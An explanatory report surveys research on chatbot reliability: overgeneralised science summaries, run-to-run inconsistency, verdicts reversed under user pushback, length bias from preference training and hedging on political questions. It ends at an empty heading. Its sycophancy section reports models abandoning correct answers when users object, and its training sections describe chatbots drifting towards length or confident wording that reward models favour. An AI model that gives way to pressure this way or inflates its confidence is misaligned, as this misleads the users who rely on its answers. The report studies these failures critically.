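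Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that preference training may cause over-generalisation, since raters may prefer confident, broad statements to heavily qualified ones. They point out that ChatGPT-4.5, which over-generalised less than ChatGPT-4o, was a preview version still in development. The explanation is plausible, but one preview model is weak support for it, and the study did not compare the same model before and after preference training.

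### Human summaries of the same papers

Scientists and journalists exaggerate findings too, so the study included a comparison with people. *NEJM Journal Watch* publishes short summaries of new medical papers, written by experts for experts. Peters and Chin-Yee had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise the full text of 100 papers it had covered. The human summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions. The odds of a summary containing them were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the human writers.

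The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread because the figure compares odds rather than percentages. If 30% of the human summaries were generalised, the odds would be 30 to 70, and multiplying them by 4.85 would give about 68% for the models, a little more than twice the human share. The gap also varied by model. Compared with the human authors, the odds were about twice as high for GPT-4 Turbo when the researchers called it directly, 17 times as high for ChatGPT-4o and 29 times as high for DeepSeek.

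The comparison sets a high standard because *Journal Watch* is written by people who know their fields and have little reason to exaggerate, whereas a university press office might. It did not include Claude, which did best on the abstracts. The analysis also did not adjust for length, which could have affected the result because longer summaries have more sentences, and a single generalised sentence is enough to change how the coders class a whole summary.

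### Asking for accuracy

In this study, telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies made exaggeration more likely, nearly doubling the odds of a generalised summary. The effect was largest for DeepSeek, whose count of such summaries rose from 46 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception and improved slightly. A third prompt, which told the models to take a deep breath and work step by step, made no significant difference overall.

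Peters and Chin-Yee compare the result to how people tend to think of a pink elephant when told not to, but they did not test whether anything similar happens in a model. The instruction might also have led to longer summaries, with more chances for a sentence to overstate the findings. They tried only one wording, so the result does not show that every request for accuracy backfires.

More specific instructions may work better, as they did for most models in the test of medical guidelines. Peters and Chin-Yee propose that developers have their models report results in the past tense, as leading medical journals tend to do, but they did not test this. A user could also ask the chatbot to include the participants, dose and study length, and to use the past tense, then compare the summary's main claim with the abstract's conclusion. For a single paper, this takes a minute or two.

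Lower randomness also helped. The odds of a generalised summary were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. A model that generalised half its summaries at 0.7 would therefore generalise about one in five at 0. Most chat websites do not let users change the temperature, but programs that call a model directly often can.

### Newer models

All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the coding with 2026 models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) offers more recent evidence on accuracy in general. As part of a larger comparison, the researchers asked GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi models to write an abstract from the full text of the researchers' own unpublished paper, which none of the models could have seen in training. They then checked every claim against the text and catalogued the errors in the models' abstracts. A single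 paper cannot show how common such errors are. The comparison also rated only overall faithfulness and did not separately measure whether claims had become too general.

The guideline test included newer models and is a more direct sign that the problem persists, because some answers made recommendations firmer or broader than they were in the source. But those models were answering clinical questions and giving a quotation after each claim, which may have kept them closer to the source than a request for a plain summary would.

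## The same question asked many times

Suppose a company gives a chatbot 100 customer comments and asks what people complain about most. If it asks again with the same comments, it should get much the same list. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi, 2026) tested eight models this way. It measures run-to-run consistency, which is how similar a model's answers are when someone repeats a question in a fresh conversation.

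The comments were anonymised support feedback from a single private source. Bagal and colleagues asked each model for the top five reasons customers gave feedback, the top three pain points and the top feature requests. Each model had all 100 comments in its input and answered each question ten times at its provider's default settings. Each answer listed themes and the number of comments that raised each one.

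### Comparing two lists of themes

Two lists rarely use the same words, so the researchers needed a rule for when two themes match. They used an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, to compare the names of the themes. Two names could match if their similarity was at least 0.82, and each theme could match only one theme in the other list. The researchers then calculated what they call theme churn:

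churn = 1 − 2M/(K₁ + K₂)

Here M is the number of matches, and K₁ and K₂ are the lengths of the two lists. If two lists of five share three themes, churn is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. Identical lists score 0, and lists with nothing in common score 1. A model's score is its churn averaged over all pairs of runs for each question, then over the three questions.

| Model | Answers in the required format, of 30 | Theme churn | Average difference in counts for matched themes |
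|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 29 | 0.616 | 11.6% |
| GLM 5.2 | 27 | 0.657 | 15.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 0.669 | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 0.706 | 8.2% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 28 | 0.715 | 24.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 14 | 0.817 | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29 | 0.854 | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30 | 0.877 | 12.8% |

For lists of five, Fable's score means about two themes matched from one run to the next, while Gemini's means fewer than one did.

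These numbers depend heavily on the matching rule. When Bagal and colleagues repeated the Fable test, churn was 0.552 with the usual cut-off, 0.357 with a looser one of 0.76, and 0.812 with a stricter one of 0.90. "Slow refunds" and "delays in returning money" describe the same complaint, but a strict rule might count them as two. The software compared only the theme names, so it could not use the summaries to correct such mistakes. The table is therefore stronger evidence of differences in the lists than of differences in the conclusions a manager would draw from them. Fable scored 0.616 in the first test and 0.552 in the second with the same comments, so small gaps between models mean little.

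Telling the model to be consistent did not solve the problem. With 1,000 comments, Claude Opus 4.8 had a churn of 0.765 even though the prompt asked for standard labels and stable boundaries between themes. Splitting the comments among ten copies of the model and merging their results, much as a deep research agent does, gave a churn of 0.841.

Churn fell to 0.104 when the model drew on a database of fixed themes and already sorted comments, and the counts for matched themes never changed. This stability is partly by design, because the names and counts came from storage, and the researchers acknowledge that rebuilding the categories could bring the instability back. Still, someone who wants to compare answers from month to month could try the same idea by choosing a list of categories first and having the chatbot sort the material into them.

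### Factual and open-ended questions

Other studies have found much higher consistency. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took 270 requests for security advice from real users' chatbot conversations and put each one to five models ten times. Llama 4 answered 97.4% of the prompts consistently, GPT-5.5 97.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 92.2% and Qwen 3 89.6%.

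Their measure is less strict. Each prompt had a checklist of what a good answer should cover, and judging models picked out the sentences in each answer that addressed it. Another model then estimated, for each of the 45 pairs of answers, how far the sentences in one implied those in the other. A prompt counted as consistent if the average estimate was above 0.5, so a few pairs could conflict without affecting the result.

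High-quality answers could also contradict each other. One user asked whether HTTPS, the system that encrypts the connection to a website, makes a site safe. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 answered that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and the validity of the site's domain, but in another it stressed that HTTPS guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality because the judges scored each one separately.

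The type of question probably explains part of the gap between the two studies. Many security questions have a standard answer, while 100 comments can reasonably be grouped in many ways. Siebers and Frantz (2026), in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, compared types of question directly. They gave DeepSeek-V3 the same research paper eight times, each time with the same 44 questions about its data, and measured how similar the answers were on a scale with a maximum of 1.

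| Type of question | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| Factual, such as the paper's publication details | 0.921 |
| Descriptive, such as which data the researchers used | 0.750 |
| Evaluative, such as how well the paper reports its data | 0.586 |
| Explanatory, such as why they chose those data | 0.551 |

The study used only one paper, and only one of the 44 questions was factual. The score measures whether two texts are about the same things, so it can drop when a model gives the same reason in different words. But the two least stable answers were about why something was absent or unused, and papers often omit such reasons. Siebers and Frantz suggest that large differences between runs can alert a reader to information missing from the paper.

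Answers to a question with only two possible answers can vary too if the evidence is weak. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave AI agents financial data and had them decide whether the data could predict returns. The three strongest models tested reached the same conclusion in all three runs for 70% to 85% of the data sets. Qwen3-32B, an open model, did so for 45% of the data sets with no real effect and only 15% of those with a weak one. There were 20 data sets of each kind, so the percentages are rough.

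### Why the answers change

**Sampling.** A starting value, or seed, determines the sequence of numbers used to choose tokens at random. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that a run is often repeatable if the model, the input, the settings and the state of this sequence all stay the same. Of these, a person typing into a chat window usually controls only part of the input. The rest of the input may change without their knowledge if the chatbot adds saved memories from earlier conversations.

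**Numerical differences on the server.** Rounding differences can change the output even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines had a Qwen model complete one prompt 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different texts, according to *The Unseen Variable*. With software that kept the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these differences hardly affect tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but matter for those between 0.2 and 0.8. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in models that write a reasoning trace, a small difference near the start can lead to different reasoning and a different answer.

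Even when requests aren't processed in batches, answers can also vary because servers save their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another request begins the same way, which changes how many tokens the model processes at once. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied this by sending requests one at a time to rule out the effects of batching. It cites research in which test scores moved by up to 16.6 percentage points when only the software running the model changed.

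**Changed search results.** Pages and rankings change, so a chatbot that searches may not receive the same material twice. *TaxoBench* (2026), a test of how well models find and organise research papers, ran every model three times. When the models received a fixed set of papers, one of the main scores varied by less than half a percentage point. Scores varied more when the models had to search for the papers. Individual answers can differ even when scores are stable, because the differences can cancel out in an average.

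**Reworded prompts.** Rephrasing a question changes the input, so a different answer is not strictly a failure of run-to-run consistency. It still matters in practice because few people word a question the same way twice. The effect is hard to predict. As the previous section described, an instruction to avoid inaccuracies made most models' science summaries more prone to overstatement. By contrast, *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues, 2026) tried three styles of prompt on exam questions about Scrum, a method of managing software projects, and Gemini 3 Flash came first of three models with every style.

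A company can change a model or its system prompt without changing the name that users see. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns developers that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and provides a code, called a system fingerprint, to help them track changes. An answer from March and one from September may therefore come from different models.

In the study of customer comments, the prompt and the comments stayed the same and the model didn't need to search, so most of the variation probably came from sampling and the servers. This suggests that these two causes alone can change a list considerably when many answers are acceptable.

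### Stable answers that are wrong

If a model's runs are independent and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that ten runs are all right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. It is therefore normal for a fairly accurate model to give at least one wrong answer in ten runs. A majority vote would be very reliable under the same assumptions, since at least six of the ten answers would be right more than 99.8% of the time.

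Real runs are not independent in this way. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT judge 719 hypotheses from business journals as true or false, ten times each with the same prompt. They counted an answer as right if it matched the original study's finding. In mid-2025, with GPT-5 mini, 80% of the answers were right. If every run had been independent, with the same 80% chance of a right answer for every hypothesis, ChatGPT would have been right all ten times on about 11% of the hypotheses. It was right all ten times on 72.9% and wrong all ten times on 13.9%.

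ChatGPT gave the same answer all ten times for 86.8% of the hypotheses, counting both right and wrong answers, up from 80.2% with GPT-3.5 a year earlier. Among the rest, Cicek recalls several cases with "five true, five false". *AI gets a D*, Washington State University's press article on the study, presents the 73% as evidence of inconsistency, but that figure leaves out the hypotheses ChatGPT got wrong all ten times.

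When all ten answers agreed, they were right for 84% of the hypotheses (72.9 out of 86.8). For the hypotheses with mixed answers, the overall accuracy implies that only about 54% of the answers were right, little better than chance. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning, but about 70% of all the wrong answers were on hypotheses that ChatGPT got wrong every time, and repetition could not have exposed those. A majority vote would have been right for at most 82% of the hypotheses, 2 percentage points more than a single answer, and would have taken ten times the work.

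Most of ChatGPT's errors were calling unsupported hypotheses true. It was right only 16.4% of the time about hypotheses that the original studies had not supported. At least 76% of the hypotheses must have been supported for its overall accuracy to reach 80%, so a program that always answered "true" would have done almost as well. Cicek and colleagues compare the result with the 50% expected from random guessing, which makes ChatGPT look better than it was.

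Vilar and colleagues found stable errors in newer models too. They ran three models five times on 993 exam questions, and accuracy varied little between runs. The mistakes were "systematic rather than random". For example, models used the common meaning of a term where the official guide defines it more strictly. A model that learned the common meaning in training is likely to repeat it in every run.

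Of the five models that answered the security questions, Llama 4 was the most consistent and had the lowest average quality, at 6.71 out of 10. In one answer, it misinterpreted "dox", which means to publish someone's private details, as the antibiotic doxycycline.

Repeated runs are most useful when a model is guessing, as it does when it invents references. They help much less when every run shares the same cause of error, such as a common misconception or a misleading page at the top of the search results. Asking a model from another company or reading the original source is a better check for these errors.

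A user who asks only two or three times can also miss instability. Suppose a model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. Three runs will all agree with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52, so a user who asks three times has a 48% chance of noticing the problem. With ten runs, the chance rises to about 89%.

### When the user objects

An answer can also change because the user dislikes it. This is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy. In the *FlipFlop Experiment* of 2023, models' accuracy fell by 5% to 25% after the user asked "Are you sure?"

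*Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models judged short texts, deciding, for example, whether a chatbot's reply was safe or whether a person or an AI had written a passage. They gave one of two verdicts or a score from 1 to 5. The researchers then challenged each verdict up to ten times in the same conversation. The table shows how many verdicts had changed after the first and the tenth challenge. A score counted as changed if it moved by at least two points.

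| Challenge | Two verdicts, after 1 | Two verdicts, after 10 | Five-point score, after 1 | Five-point score, after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| An argument for the opposite verdict | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| A claim that an expert disagrees | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| A false claim that several reviewers disagree | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
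| Arguments that another model adapts to each reply | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

The paper's abstract gives higher figures of 25% to 71% for scripted challenges and 62% to 91% for the adaptive ones. The first range fits only the tasks with two verdicts and the false claim about reviewers. The second may be higher than the table's figures because three different models tried to change each verdict, and a verdict may have counted as changed if any one of them succeeded.

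The researchers also deliberately chose borderline texts. On an ordinary sample from one of the data sets, the rates for scripted challenges were 5 to 13 percentage points lower, while the rate for adaptive arguments barely changed. The researchers did not test people in the same way, so the results cannot show whether human judges would stick to their answers more often.

Consistency between runs did not predict resistance to pressure. When the researchers repeated the question, added meaningless text or swapped the order of two arguments, Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 2% of its verdicts, the lowest rate of the nine models. Under sustained pressure it changed 44%, and only three models changed more. A user who gets the same answer ten times therefore cannot assume that the chatbot will keep it when the user objects.

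The more evenly the nine models were split on a text before any challenge, the more likely their verdicts on it were to change under pressure. This disagreement between models was a better warning sign than disagreement between one model's repeated runs (average correlation 0.59, compared with 0.42).

### Good and bad reasons to change an answer

A chatbot should sometimes change its answer. Suppose it cites the trial of naps for the claim that naps strengthen long-term memory, and the user points out that the two groups did equally well a week later. The user has supplied a fact from the source, and the chatbot should withdraw the claim. If the user instead replies "I'm fairly sure that's wrong", the chatbot has learned only that the user doubts the claim. It could check the trial again, but it has no reason to reverse its answer.

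If three independent reviewers really had disagreed with a verdict, that would be a reason to reconsider it. The models in *Jagged Judges* could not know that this claim was false, so some of the resulting changes may reflect reasonable trust in the user. Mild doubt gives a model no comparable reason to reconsider, yet it changed 14% of the two-way verdicts at the first attempt.

The researchers also compared the changes with the correct labels, where these existed. Under the scripted challenges, 56% to 63% of changes moved away from the right answer, as did 70% of those under the adaptive arguments. They conclude that the changes usually reflect giving in to pressure more than accurate reassessment.

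That conclusion needs a comparison with the models' starting accuracy. If a model is right on 60% of two-way verdicts and reverses some of them at random, 60% of the reversals will turn a right answer into a wrong one. The figures for scripted challenges could therefore come from models that changed their answers about equally often whether they were right or wrong. Either way, a changed answer after an objection is poor evidence that the first answer was wrong.

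A model can also lean towards the user's view before the user objects. ChatGPT often calls hypotheses true, which Cicek and colleagues interpret as a tendency to confirm any statement it receives. This may be sycophancy, but it could also be a sensible guess when the model has no information about the study, if most published hypotheses are supported, as most in their sample were.

Reversing the statement would help separate the two explanations. A model that accepts both "emotional advertising increases purchases" and "emotional advertising reduces purchases" is agreeing with the user. If it accepts only the first, it may be relying on what published studies tend to find. Users can run the same test on their own questions by stating opposite preferences in two new conversations.

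## Answers longer than the question needs

A chatbot can answer a question correctly in one word and then write several more paragraphs. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measured how much text models add when a very short answer is enough. Their test, YapBench, has 304 English prompts of three types.

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Example | Sufficient answer |
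|---|---|---|---|
| Vague or meaningless input | 60 | ":):):)" | "Could you clarify your question?" |
| Factual question | 126 | "Who wrote 1984?" | "George Orwell" |
| Request for one line of code | 118 | "Count lines in file.txt using wc" | "wc -l file.txt" |

For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that was still correct and clear. They revised or dropped prompts they kept disagreeing on. A model's excess is the number of characters it writes beyond the length of that shortest answer.

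For example, "0" is enough to answer the question "What is water's freezing point in Celsius?" A typical long answer begins "Water freezes at 0 °C (32 °F) at standard atmospheric pressure" and adds that impurities or changes in pressure can shift the freezing point slightly. The researchers count 147 characters in this answer, so its excess over the one-character answer is 146.

They took each model's median excess for each type of prompt and averaged the three medians. The table shows 10 of the 76 models and settings they tested.

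| Model | Average | Vague input | Factual question | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GLM-4.7 | 66 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 167 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 426 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 |
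| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 540 | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

Of the 76 models in the table, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest, had the lowest average excess length and GLM-4.5 had the highest. Requests for code produced the largest excess for 50 models, vague input for 16 and factual questions for 10. Models often surrounded a single command with headings, explanations and variations. Given only the number "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote about molybdenum, rainbows, baseball and Spider-Man before it asked what the user had in mind.

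Borisov and colleagues conclude that excess length has tended to increase over time, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between release date and excess was 0.21 among the 57 models with a known date, so date accounts for about 4% of the variation. A correlation this small would arise by chance more than one time in ten. Some model families clearly improved. GLM's average excess fell from 1,427 to 66 in two versions, and OpenAI's fell from 167 for GPT-4o to 87 for GPT-5.2. Google's Flash models fell from 327 to 211, then rose to 339.

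The effect of a reasoning trace on the length of the visible answer varied by model. Turning it on hardly changed the average length for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but halved it for DeepSeek V3.2 and tripled it for Qwen-Plus.

YapBench contains no research questions and tests only models from 2025 or earlier. It also tests them without a system prompt, so a chatbot may give shorter answers in its app if the system prompt there asks for brevity.

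### How training can reward length

Length bias is a preference for longer answers even when the extra text does not improve them. Preference training can turn a slight length bias into a strong habit of giving long answers.

The process starts with raters who compare two answers to the same prompt. In one set of human comparisons, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the preferred answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. People sometimes choose the shorter answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a test set from cases where they did so even though the longer answer was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting.

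Developers then train a reward model, which gives each answer a score in imitation of the raters' choices. In the usual method, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Length is much easier to detect than quality, so the reward model may learn to use it as a substitute. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many scoring rules can explain the same choices by raters. So the choices alone may not show whether raters wanted more text or something that often comes with it, such as more evidence.

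Finally, developers train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. If this training runs to its theoretical end point, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(score/β)

where β controls how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose a model has two equally good and equally likely answers, and the longer one scores 0.05 more. A rater would choose the longer one only 51.2% of the time. With β = 0.02, a value Lamparth and colleagues used in an experiment, the longer answer becomes e^2.5, or about 12, times as likely as the shorter one. The model would then give it about 92% of the time. Real training may stop well before this point, but the example shows how a bias too small to notice in the ratings can dominate the answers.

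### Length bias in models that judge answers

Developers also use models as raters, and some of these models have a clear length bias. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models 50 pairs of answers, each pairing an answer with a padded version about 2.8 times as long. The bias score is the share of pairs where the model chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter one. It was 0.44 for Llama 3.3, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With only 50 pairs, the two negative scores could be due to chance.

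Formatting had a larger effect. When the content was the same, four of the five models strongly favoured the version with headings and bullet points over plain prose, with scores from 0.40 to 0.76. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on average.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that models ranking medical answers favoured longer ones. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher on one set of questions, and up to 3 places higher in simulated conversations. However, the comparison did not control for quality, so some longer answers may have deserved their higher rank.

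Soumik's test also included 25 pairs in which one answer was a cut-off version of the other, so the longer one was more complete. All five models chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, including the two that did not favour padding. A rater with no length bias should still often choose the longer answer, and a developer who removes every link between length and score would also remove the reward for completeness.

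### When a correction causes another bias

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether reward models could tell right answers from wrong ones regardless of length. They used school maths problems because padding a solution need not make it wrong. They compared each wrong solution (about 184 words on average) with a correct one (about 171 words) and with a padded version of the correct one (about 477 words). An unbiased reward model should choose the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

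None of the five reward models managed this. The oldest did no better than chance when the solutions were similar in length, but often chose the correct one when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and scored some short wrong solutions higher than long correct ones. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this may have caused the overcorrection.

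Lamparth and colleagues tested the effect on the chatbot itself by training a small Llama model with one of these reward models. In some runs, they deducted 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens. The penalty made the answers shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left both confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the change.

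When length no longer earns a higher score, training pushes the model towards other features that do, which researchers call reward bias substitution. Confident wording is likely to be one of these features, because all five reward models in the maths test also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure".

The experiment used only one small model, so it cannot show how often this happens in commercial chatbots. But developers may not be looking for it. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule it out. They recommend examining the trained model's own answers for changes in length, confidence and sycophancy, because testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers can miss the problem.

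### Whether a long answer signals uncertainty

Models also sometimes write more when they are unsure. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call this "verbosity compensation". They gave 14 models questions with correct answers of one to three tokens, told them to be as concise as possible, and counted any answer of more than three tokens as verbose. One model, for example, described the size of a paper's 3,029-item dataset as "very large".

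The share of verbose answers ranged from 14% for Llama 3 70B to 74% for Mistral 7B. GPT-4o averaged 29% but reached 50% on questions about books and film scripts. Verbose answers were usually less accurate. On questions about scientific papers, they contained 42% of the words in the correct answer, compared with 63% for concise ones. The gap averaged 12 percentage points across all models and question sets, though verbose answers did better in a few cases.

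Longer answers also went with greater uncertainty in the four models whose uncertainty the researchers measured. The researchers suggest that this starts with the first token. If the model is unsure of a number, no single number has a high probability, and a safe word such as "It" may be more probable than any of them. The sentence can't end there, so the model has to continue.

The study does not show that length causes errors. A hard question can make a model's answer both long and wrong, and shortening the answer would not correct it. It also does not show that long answers in ordinary use are a sign of uncertainty, because these models had been told to be brief, whereas a chatbot in ordinary use may write at length by default. In YapBench, three models correctly answered that Jupiter is the largest planet and then described its size or mass, though they were probably sure of the answer.

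### What the extra text costs, and when it helps

A later experiment varied length directly. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that 94.5% of the facts in a model's biographies were correct when it had to write 100 words, and 90.5% when it wrote around 500. When the model described other subjects, accuracy fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%. A likely reason is that, in a longer text, the model runs out of the facts it reproduces most reliably and has to include others.

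The number of errors grows faster than these percentages because longer answers also contain more claims. If a biography has one checkable claim every ten words, the 100-word version has 10 claims and about 0.6 errors, while the 500-word version has 50 claims and nearly 5 errors. A researcher would have to check five times as many claims and find about nine times as many errors. In deep research reports, each claim can also become less well supported as the number of sources grows.

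One YapBench example shows how extra text can spoil a correct answer. Asked for the smallest planet in the solar system, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 km. It then added that Pluto has a larger diameter than Mercury, but gave Pluto's diameter as 2,377 km. Borisov and colleagues did not score correctness, so YapBench counts this sentence only as extra length.

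It also counts useful explanations as excess. When Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica as the largest desert, it explained that scientists define deserts by low precipitation. Without that explanation, a reader who expected the Sahara might think the answer was wrong. Research answers need this kind of context even more. For example, an answer about the trial of naps should include the result after a week.

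### Asking for a shorter answer

Some models have a setting for answer length. Borisov and colleagues planned to compare these settings but report results only for reasoning traces, so there is better evidence on instructions to be brief.

*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) found that judging models rated 7.2% of news summaries inaccurate without a length limit and 5.0% with a 50-word limit. But the test with the limit left out Jais-70B, one of the six models in the test without it. If Jais-70B had a rate of 18%, the other five would have averaged 5.0% without the limit too, and its omission would explain the whole drop.

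Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports a larger gain. Asking for brief answers raised large models' accuracy from about 40% to 67% on 115 problems that Hakim had selected from 1,485 because small models did better on them. The large models had done badly on these problems with the standard prompt, so almost any change of prompt might have helped. Even if brevity did no harm on the other problems, the gain across all 1,485 would be only about 2 percentage points. On reading comprehension, brevity did not help the large models catch up with the small ones.

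DIGIT reports that Giskard, a company that tests AI models, found in 2025 that most models were less reliable on facts when asked for short answers. In the worst cases, resistance to hallucination fell by 20%. According to Giskard's *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, the tests included debunking false claims. This may explain part of the result, because correcting a false assumption usually takes more words than accepting it.

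Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Code, its programming tool. On 16 April 2026, it added an instruction that limited final responses to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25, according to InfoQ (2026). Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, but broader tests later found a 3% drop for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction after four days and said that, combined with other prompt changes, it had reduced coding quality.

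A researcher can ask for a short answer without setting a strict word limit, and specify what it must include, such as any finding that contradicts the main conclusion. This may lead the chatbot to cut background rather than details that affect the conclusion, but none of these studies tested such a request.

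## Hedged answers on political questions

Some of the extra text in a long answer is hedging, meaning caveats, opposing views or statements of uncertainty that a model adds to a claim, whether or not the evidence calls for them. On political questions, hedging can keep a chatbot from pushing users towards one side, but it can also create false balance by presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one.

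Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested how people on opposing sides rate such answers. They chose 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and carbon taxes, and took ten questions on each from Reddit, some neutral and some heated. Five models wrote default answers to every question, in about 150 words and with no instruction on whether to take a side. GPT-5.4 also wrote a single-side answer for each side, and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing remark on the trade-offs.

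The researchers recruited 7,434 people in the United States, of whom about 45% were conservative, 40% liberal and 15% moderate. Each rater considered four issues. For each one, they gave their own position, read one answer without knowing which model had written it, and said how far they agreed with statements such as "I approve of this AI response". Approval scores run from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"), so 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree".

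| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

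### Approval from both sides

Stray and colleagues define the most neutral answer in two steps. They first discard any answer if another pleases one side more and the other side at least as much. They then pick the remaining answer with the smallest gap between the two sides. In the averages above, Grok's default answer has almost no gap, but it is discarded because the balanced answer pleases both sides more. The conservative answer remains because no other answer pleases conservatives more, but its gap is 0.26. The balanced answer is the most neutral, with a gap of 0.01.

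The researchers applied this rule to each issue separately, using each rater's position on that issue instead of their party. The balanced answer came out best on 12 of the 20 issues. On average, each group's approval was only 0.06 points lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued the group's own side. The gap was much larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval was 26% lower.

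A score of 0.68 is only mild approval. The raters were judging answers to other people's questions, and someone who wants help with a decision may have less patience for an answer that covers both sides. Approval also does not measure accuracy. The researchers chose disputes about values, so the results do not show that a balanced answer is right for a factual question.

### What raters disliked

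Raters also explained in their own words what they liked or disliked. Stray and colleagues counted an answer as disliked if its average score across all seven statements was 0.25 or lower. They used a model to sort the comments on these answers by type of complaint, and a comment could contain more than one type.

| | Default | Single-side | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that raters disliked | 7% | 14% | 4% |
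| Of these, share called one-sided | 49% | 60% | 45% |
| Share called generic or canned | 15% | 12% | 18% |
| Share accused of false balance | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| Share called unclear or incoherent | 10% | 6% | 20% |

False balance accounts for a larger share of complaints about balanced answers, but raters disliked few of those answers. Multiplying the two shares gives a false-balance complaint rate of about 0.4% for both balanced and default answers. Raters complained of one-sidedness in about 1.8% of balanced answers, 3.4% of default answers and 8.4% of single-side answers.

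Some of these complaints are hard to take literally. A single-side answer presents no second side, so the 7% accused of false balance probably reflect sorting mistakes or a loose use of the idea. Raters also called 45% of the disliked balanced answers one-sided, although these answers gave both sides equal space. Stray and colleagues point to the "hostile media effect", the tendency of people with strong views to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. Other raters objected to balance itself. One wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

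### Where the caveats come from

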